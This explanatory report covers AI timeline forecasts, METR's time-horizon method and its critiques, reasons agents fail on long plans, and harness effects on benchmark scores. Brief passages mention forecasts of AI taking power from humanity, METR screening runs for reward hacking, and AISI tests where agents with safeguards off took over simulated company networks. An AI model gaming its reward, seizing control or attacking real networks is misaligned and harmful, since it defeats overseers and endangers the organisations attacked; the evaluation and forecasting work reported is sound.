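| Erdil | The same event as Kokotajlo | about 20% |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | likely |
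| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Mowshowitz | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | expects it |

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his figure to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. By superintelligence he meant AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. In a separate forecast, he put the risk that AI takes power from humanity within the year closer to 10% than to 1%.

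In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved. Their favourite method for forecasting automated coding was to extrapolate from how often the speed gain that AI gives programmers doubles. A programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI has gained 0.5, so one doubling of the gain brings the speed to 2 times normal, and a second brings it to 3 times.

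By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had taken METR's figures to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. Kokotajlo had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but now everyone on the team thought it likely in 2027.

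They reached similar dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. This agreement adds less support than agreement between independent methods would, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, and several rely on the same 1.7 or on the staff's own reports. If METR's guess about the share due to AI is too high, several of these dates are too early.

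Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts most of the same evidence but is more cautious, warning that when progress is exponential, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can shift a predicted date a long way. Unless something slows development, Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nobody had come close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

### What divides the forecasters

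Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their disagreement in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said they differ mainly in how much they believe in the software-only loop. In the version Erdil doubts, AI keeps finding ways to get more from the same chips, through many tenfold improvements, until something like ten years of progress takes six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because the evidence isn't strong enough to support a higher estimate.

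Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speed-up. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, research on a fixed stock of chips would need 400 times as much labour to go that fast. AI might supply that much labour, but the size of the increase shows why someone who takes the computing bottleneck seriously would doubt that a doubling of progress at Anthropic is the start of a twentyfold speed-up.

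They also disagree about when AI will fully automate AI research. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that this will happen in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040. That median is consistent with a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. Erdil thinks a very fast outcome is possible, but that the remaining work could take a long time if it doesn't happen soon.

Another assumption is that a system good at AI research would soon be good at everything else. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. Patel expects other skills to follow about a year after skill at AI research, because in that year a system two or so generations beyond GPT-6 would make as much progress as developers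 made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If important skills can be learned only from real-world results that arrive slowly, AI could become superhuman at AI research and still take years to cross the human range in other work.

Christiano's and the AI Futures Project's forecasts also depend on companies continuing at full speed. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and the AI Futures Project wants a pause or a substantial slowdown. If companies took that advice, superintelligence could arrive much later, and the delay wouldn't show that either forecast had misjudged the loop.

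## How long a task can language-model agents finish?

An agent can take over research only if it can carry a project through many dependent steps. The best-known measure of how close agents have come is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The best model had a horizon of about four minutes in early 2023 and about a working week by November 2026.

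### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.
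3. It runs each agent six times on every task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and correct the scores.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, write the curve as

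ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the agent's ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left-hand side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. The curve then gives these chances of success:

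| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. A new version with twice the horizon would succeed on 65% of two-hour tasks, up from 50%. One doubling is therefore a smaller improvement than it sounds. Raising the success rate on tasks of a fixed length from 10% to 90% takes about seven doublings.

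### What the number doesn't mean

The time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can keep running. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. Doing many short tasks in a row doesn't lengthen an agent's horizon. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

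The horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job AI can do. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace, although company bosses have changed strategy because of it. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, and nobody can score the results automatically. METR also times people who are new to the task, so an eight-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer eight hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

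Retrying a task helps agents much less than a 50% success rate suggests, because they tend to repeat their successes and failures. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would be enough to solve 97% of tasks. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, a model got the same result on every run of a task, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

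### The record up to November 2026

In its March 2025 paper, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried other curves, and exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line.

In January 2026 METR revised the estimates with a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170. It more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times on both sets:

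| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On either set of tasks, the horizon has grown faster in recent years than over the whole period. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. They lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, so growth between the two models looks faster. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different things.

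The estimates also became less certain as agents improved.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

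After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, the figure for Opus 4.5 became the 293 minutes that Lewis quotes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, uses the earlier figure from the original tasks, "4 hours and 50 minutes", as its example. That estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval that ran from under two hours to 21 hours at the time.

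The intervals widened because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the 50% point, it needs tasks that an agent fails about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

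METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore continued after the old tasks stopped being informative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the added tasks' lengths are estimates, and that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement.

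A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of ten. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimated the growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024.

Agents have also improved faster than people who follow them closely predicted. In January 2026 Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. In November METR measured a horizon of a working week, at the upper end of that range. By March, after Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra had raised the prediction, guessing that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure is well short of that, though METR obtained it with a new set of tasks.

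### Can the hours be trusted?

The human times are the weakest part of the data. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks by January 2026, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters by including the uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation.

The horizons themselves are uncertain. People differ in speed, and an error as large as the typical difference between them would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A 40-hour horizon could then really be 17 hours or 92. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest often don't finish. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

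The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, every horizon is too, and the horizon still takes just as long to double. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the longer, harder tasks to stronger people, which nobody outside METR can check. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

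Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the shape of this relationship instead of assuming a straight line. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

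Lewis complains that the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, measured in minutes, exceeds all earlier progress. That rise is only 1.3 doublings, which seems much more reasonable. But doublings are a fair scale only if each one represents a similar improvement, and the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes represent improvements of different sizes.

The correction mostly affects models from GPT-4's period. For the strongest models, the new curves and METR's are nearly the same, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart is a good record of how fast models have improved at METR's tasks, even where the hours on its axis shouldn't be taken literally.

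A more basic requirement is that longer tasks be harder for AI. This holds for METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relationship between length and difficulty when it tried the same method on questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of work. When task length predicts success poorly, β is small and the horizon becomes almost meaningless. In the example above, a rise in success from 50% to 65% on two-hour tasks doubled the horizon. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same rise would multiply the horizon by 64.

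The slope also affects how sudden progress feels. With a β of 0.6 and a doubling every 3.6 months, AI would go from a 10% success rate to 90% on tasks of a given length in a little over two years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) disputes that AI overtakes workers in such surges. AI could still surge in software while improving more slowly and evenly at work where task length matters less.

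### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to support the conclusions people draw from them. METR accepts much of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

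OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours. If longer tasks are harder, the agents' 50% horizon for that work was at most about three hours, less than a tenth of the working week in METR's update.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. Naam estimated METR's horizon for particular models from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon inside Google. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend.

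Part of this gap comes from how the two are compared. Naam's figures for METR are extrapolations, not measurements. A company also judges a task's length by how long its own researchers, who already know the code, would need. METR's newcomers would take longer, so the same task would count as longer on METR's scale. But familiarity alone seems unlikely to make people thirty or forty times as fast. For untidy work inside a company, METR's horizon is best read as a sign of the direction of progress rather than the number of hours of work a manager could safely delegate.

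### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and records whether an agent can take one over from start to finish. This gives evidence about long tasks that doesn't depend on timing people.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network without help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened that network and had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

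The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the agents more initial access than the institute had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that these models could take over a real company whose security staff were watching. But the agents completed a long chain of dependent steps every time, while a slightly older model always failed. METR's curve describes averages over many different tasks, so it would not have led anyone to expect such an abrupt change on a single task.

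### From a working week to a working year

The table extrapolates METR's trend to projects that take a person a year, counting from November 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, and log₂(50) is 5.6, so the horizon would have to double 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year. The second row assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, which adds another 2.3 doublings.

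| Success on year-long tasks | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 months (early 2030) | 20 months (mid-2028) |
| 80% | 56 months (mid-2031) | 29 months (spring 2029) |

The dates depend far more on the choice of doubling time than on the uncertain starting point. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter or longer than 40 hours, the dates move by four months at the faster pace and eight months at the slower one.

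These dates show only where the past trend would lead if it continued. Nothing in METR's method produces exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation doesn't use the models' release dates, so the trend is only a pattern in past results. The relationship between human time and difficulty could also change, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. The data they analysed go up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same line. Checking would be very expensive, because METR usually times about four people per task, so a single year-long task would take about four years of expert work.

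The pace may not last either. The LessWrong post that put growth at ten times a year also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. Developers can quickly increase the computing used for reinforcement learning while its share is small, but later it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where work is easy to check, so even an accurate extrapolation might not apply to other work. AI that speeds up its own development could instead shorten the doubling time further.

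Cotra raises a more interesting problem: there may be few true year-long tasks. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, though the parts still affect one another. Dividing a month's work often helps, and people nearly always break projects that take years into smaller pieces for a team. Cotra compares large software projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. A mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture may be an exception.

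If that is right, agents might not need a 2,000-hour horizon to do 2,000 hours of work. Cotra suggests that once agents can consistently do tasks of about 80 hours, some could manage a project and divide it up, while others do the pieces and keep careful records. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, agents with a 50% horizon of 40 hours are 3.3 doublings away from this. At the faster pace, that would take one year, compared with 29 months for agents that have to do all 2,000 hours as a single task.

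By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, even though the longest measured time horizon was about 12 hours. Both programs had unusually precise specifications, which made the work easier to divide. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so that a project wouldn't count as hard just because it is big.

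Cotra doubts that dividing the work will be enough for every project. People on a team rely on a shared sense of what the whole project is for, and much of it never gets into the list of tasks. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that understanding might take two months. Agents have some advantage because they cost little to run and can keep doing tedious work, so they can write far more documentation than a human team would. But some agent still has to plan the division, notice when the plan is failing and change it, and that work is harder to divide.

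## Why do agents fail in long plans?

An agent can be good at every step of a plan and still usually fail to finish it. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting through n steps is then pⁿ, and the number of steps at which that chance falls to s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
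|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails at nearly two-thirds of hundred-step tasks. If it makes a tenth as many errors, it can finish plans ten times as long just as often. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises its score from 99% to 99.9%, which looks negligible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that time horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests level off. By this arithmetic, an agent would have to make errors about a fiftieth as often to go from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year.

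### A half-life for agents

METR's tasks don't come divided into equal steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore applied the same reasoning to human working time. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate on a task that takes people time t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

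Here h is the 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. The best agent in METR's original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That is a quarter, not a third, but Ord considers it close enough given how noisy the data are. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Agents would need about two years to gain each nine on tasks of a given length at METR's original doubling time of seven months, and about one year at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

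People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The professionals in METR's data completed about half of 90-minute tasks. At a constant failure rate they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their mistakes. But the data combine people of different ability, and the most able could account for most of the success on long tasks even if each person failed at a constant rate.

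### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with one more adjustable number, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both versions to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the level METR measured in November 2026.

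| Success rate | Task length at a constant rate | Task length if k is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 20% | 93 hours | 163 hours |

The new curve is more favourable to agents on very long tasks and much less favourable on short tasks that need high reliability. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and its 99% horizon is about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". This is a serious gap, because a lot of useful work needs that level of reliability.

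Even if k is below 1, an agent may not become more reliable as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 50% at about three hours. A constant failure rate would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but the mixture gives 30%. The failure rate hasn't fallen within any task, but the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by then, so its remaining successes are nearly all on easy ones.

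METR's repeated runs of each task help distinguish between the two explanations. Zhao found no sign in these runs that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and some evidence that it rises for several of the leading models. But this interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested a version of that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 steps and 48 steps. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version, but in only 573 of 800 on the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains.

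When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to the level of the short task. This supports dividing a long project into parts, provided that the result of each part can be checked. The experiment has no human baseline, and neither model worked as an agent with tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller on METR's tasks.

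### Errors that agents repair and errors that mislead them

The formula pⁿ also assumes that any error makes the whole plan fail. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. The plan length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693. Noticing and repairing errors can therefore extend a plan as much as making a tenth as many errors.

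Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

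To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers there were, the worse the models did on turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better when it was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors. A likely reason is that pre-training teaches models to predict how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes will probably continue with another mistake.

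Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to give the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The record also left out their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many numbers a reasoning model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below shows the corresponding accuracy per step, calculated with the formula above.

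| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first and last of the four models differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step, but GPT-5 could complete a sum 18 times as long. Newer models have overtaken all four. The main results include no human baseline, although Sinha and colleagues say that people usually get better at a task with practice.

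### Short-sighted first moves

An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong steps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that agents had to answer by following several links in the right order through a network of facts. Each network contained a route to the answer, so a failure couldn't be due to missing information.

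They compared four ways of choosing a route:

- Single step takes whichever link looks best at the moment.
- Beam search keeps several partial routes open but still ranks them by how good each step looked.
- Lookahead simulates a few steps beyond each option before choosing.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates whole routes and uses the results to re-rate the first step. It then takes only that step and plans again.

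The researchers also set traps, which were links that looked best at first but led to poor routes.

| Method | Fell into the trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

Considering more routes at once didn't help agents avoid the traps, because the agents still judged each route by its early steps. The first move was decisive, since the methods did equally well when the researchers forced every agent to make the right one, and all of them failed when every agent was forced into the trap.

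Looking ahead could also make up for a weaker model. In five of six comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did better with FLARE than the much larger GPT-4o did working one step at a time, and the two practically tied in the sixth. Newer models have overtaken both. The main results include no human baseline.

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning step by step is fundamentally different from planning, and that better reasoning won't close the gap. They prove that for any fixed way of scoring the next step, some environment exists in which following the scores leads to complete failure. The proof covers only the worst case and doesn't show that such environments are common. Their results also suggest that training can supply much of what is missing. On simulated household tasks, an agent that chose step by step succeeded 61.3% of the time, one with FLARE 77.8%, and one trained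 by reinforcement learning to think before acting 77.4%.

### Planning and memory failures in longer tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more realistic work. Their study, HORIZON, collected over 3,100 runs on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one.

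For GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success usually held steady or slipped a little as tasks grew longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in website tasks and later in operating system and database tasks. In robot tasks, success fell steeply from the start. A constant failure rate would not explain the usual pattern, because it would cause the largest losses at the beginning. Steps may become harder when they belong to a longer task, as in Zhao's experiment, or the number of actions may grow faster than the number of subtasks.

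A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. Four types that arise while an agent is carrying out a task made up 72.5% of failures: bad plans, misread instructions, trouble with the environment and earlier errors that build up. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, forgetting and false assumptions. The researchers emphasise both planning and memory as the main problems in long tasks, but memory problems account for at most about a quarter of the failures.

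The failure types are partly a matter of opinion. On a sample of 40 failed runs, two human experts had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The language model's agreement score with one human was 0.84.

The HORIZON researchers think that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their data can't establish this, because newer models have overtaken the two they plotted. Since GPT-5 came out, the longest time horizon METR has measured has grown from a few hours to a working week. The main HORIZON results also lack a human baseline, so they don't show whether people would also fail the longest versions of the tasks.

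### Forgetting and drifting goals

An agent may forget something because its record has outgrown the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It can also overlook an instruction that is still in the window. In one example from HORIZON, an agent shopping for a new product set the right filter at the start, but after a long series of pages it added a refurbished one to the cart, even though the condition was still in its record.

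Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that researchers often confuse the length of a task with the size of the context window and with lasting memory. A model with an enormous window may still start every session with no memory of the last one, and a model with a small window can get through a long task if its harness summarises the work well. None of the three guarantees what they call "coherence", an agent's ability to keep acting on one consistent understanding of its goal.

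Simulated businesses test whether agents stay coherent over a longer period. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model they tested had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot an order or misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a larger window probably would not have prevented them. Newer models have outperformed every model in that first test.

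Models have become better at finding information in long records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which a model must pick out particular passages from a text of 512,000 to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. But an agent also has to realise that it needs to look something up, which this test doesn't measure.

When a record gets too long, the model usually replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. Each summary may leave out details, such as why an earlier repair failed, so the agent may try the same repair again. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can instead keep notes and search the original record.

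OpenAI also describes a form of goal drift in its earlier models. If a user added a comment partway through a task, the model sometimes treated it as a new goal and lost track of the original request. OpenAI reports that Astra can take in new requirements and answer side questions without dropping the main task. This is weaker evidence than the retrieval scores because it is the developer's own description, not a measurement.

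### How much depends on the harness?

Chen and colleagues say nobody knows how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from its harness, and they count this among the field's most important open problems. A 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3 provides unusually clear evidence on this question. In this test from the ARC Prize Foundation, an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched.

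In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long.

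OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on a non-public set of games, using both kinds of harness. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

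| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort, so the model and the harness don't each account for a fixed share of these scores. With the better harness, extra thinking made almost no difference, presumably because Astra no longer had to rediscover the rules before each move.

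The model still mattered a great deal. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's score was also higher than the 38.3% Sol reached with its reasoning preserved, but this comparison is rough because that result comes from the public games.

The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. These people came from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So Astra is well above a typical person at these games, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would beat the best players.

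ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize responded to the July results by saying that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself which notes to keep. OpenAI replies that its settings match how people actually use its models. OpenAI has the better case when the aim is to judge what an agent can do in practice, because customers get the model with its harness. The standard harness is better for testing whether a model can manage its own memory. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

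The dispute also casts some doubt on studies that diagnose failures from an agent's behaviour. The harness kept deleting GPT-5.6 Sol's thoughts, which caused much of its trouble. But because the model dwelt on each move and made little progress, it looked unable to learn or plan. Some of the failures that HORIZON labels as bad planning could have a similar cause.

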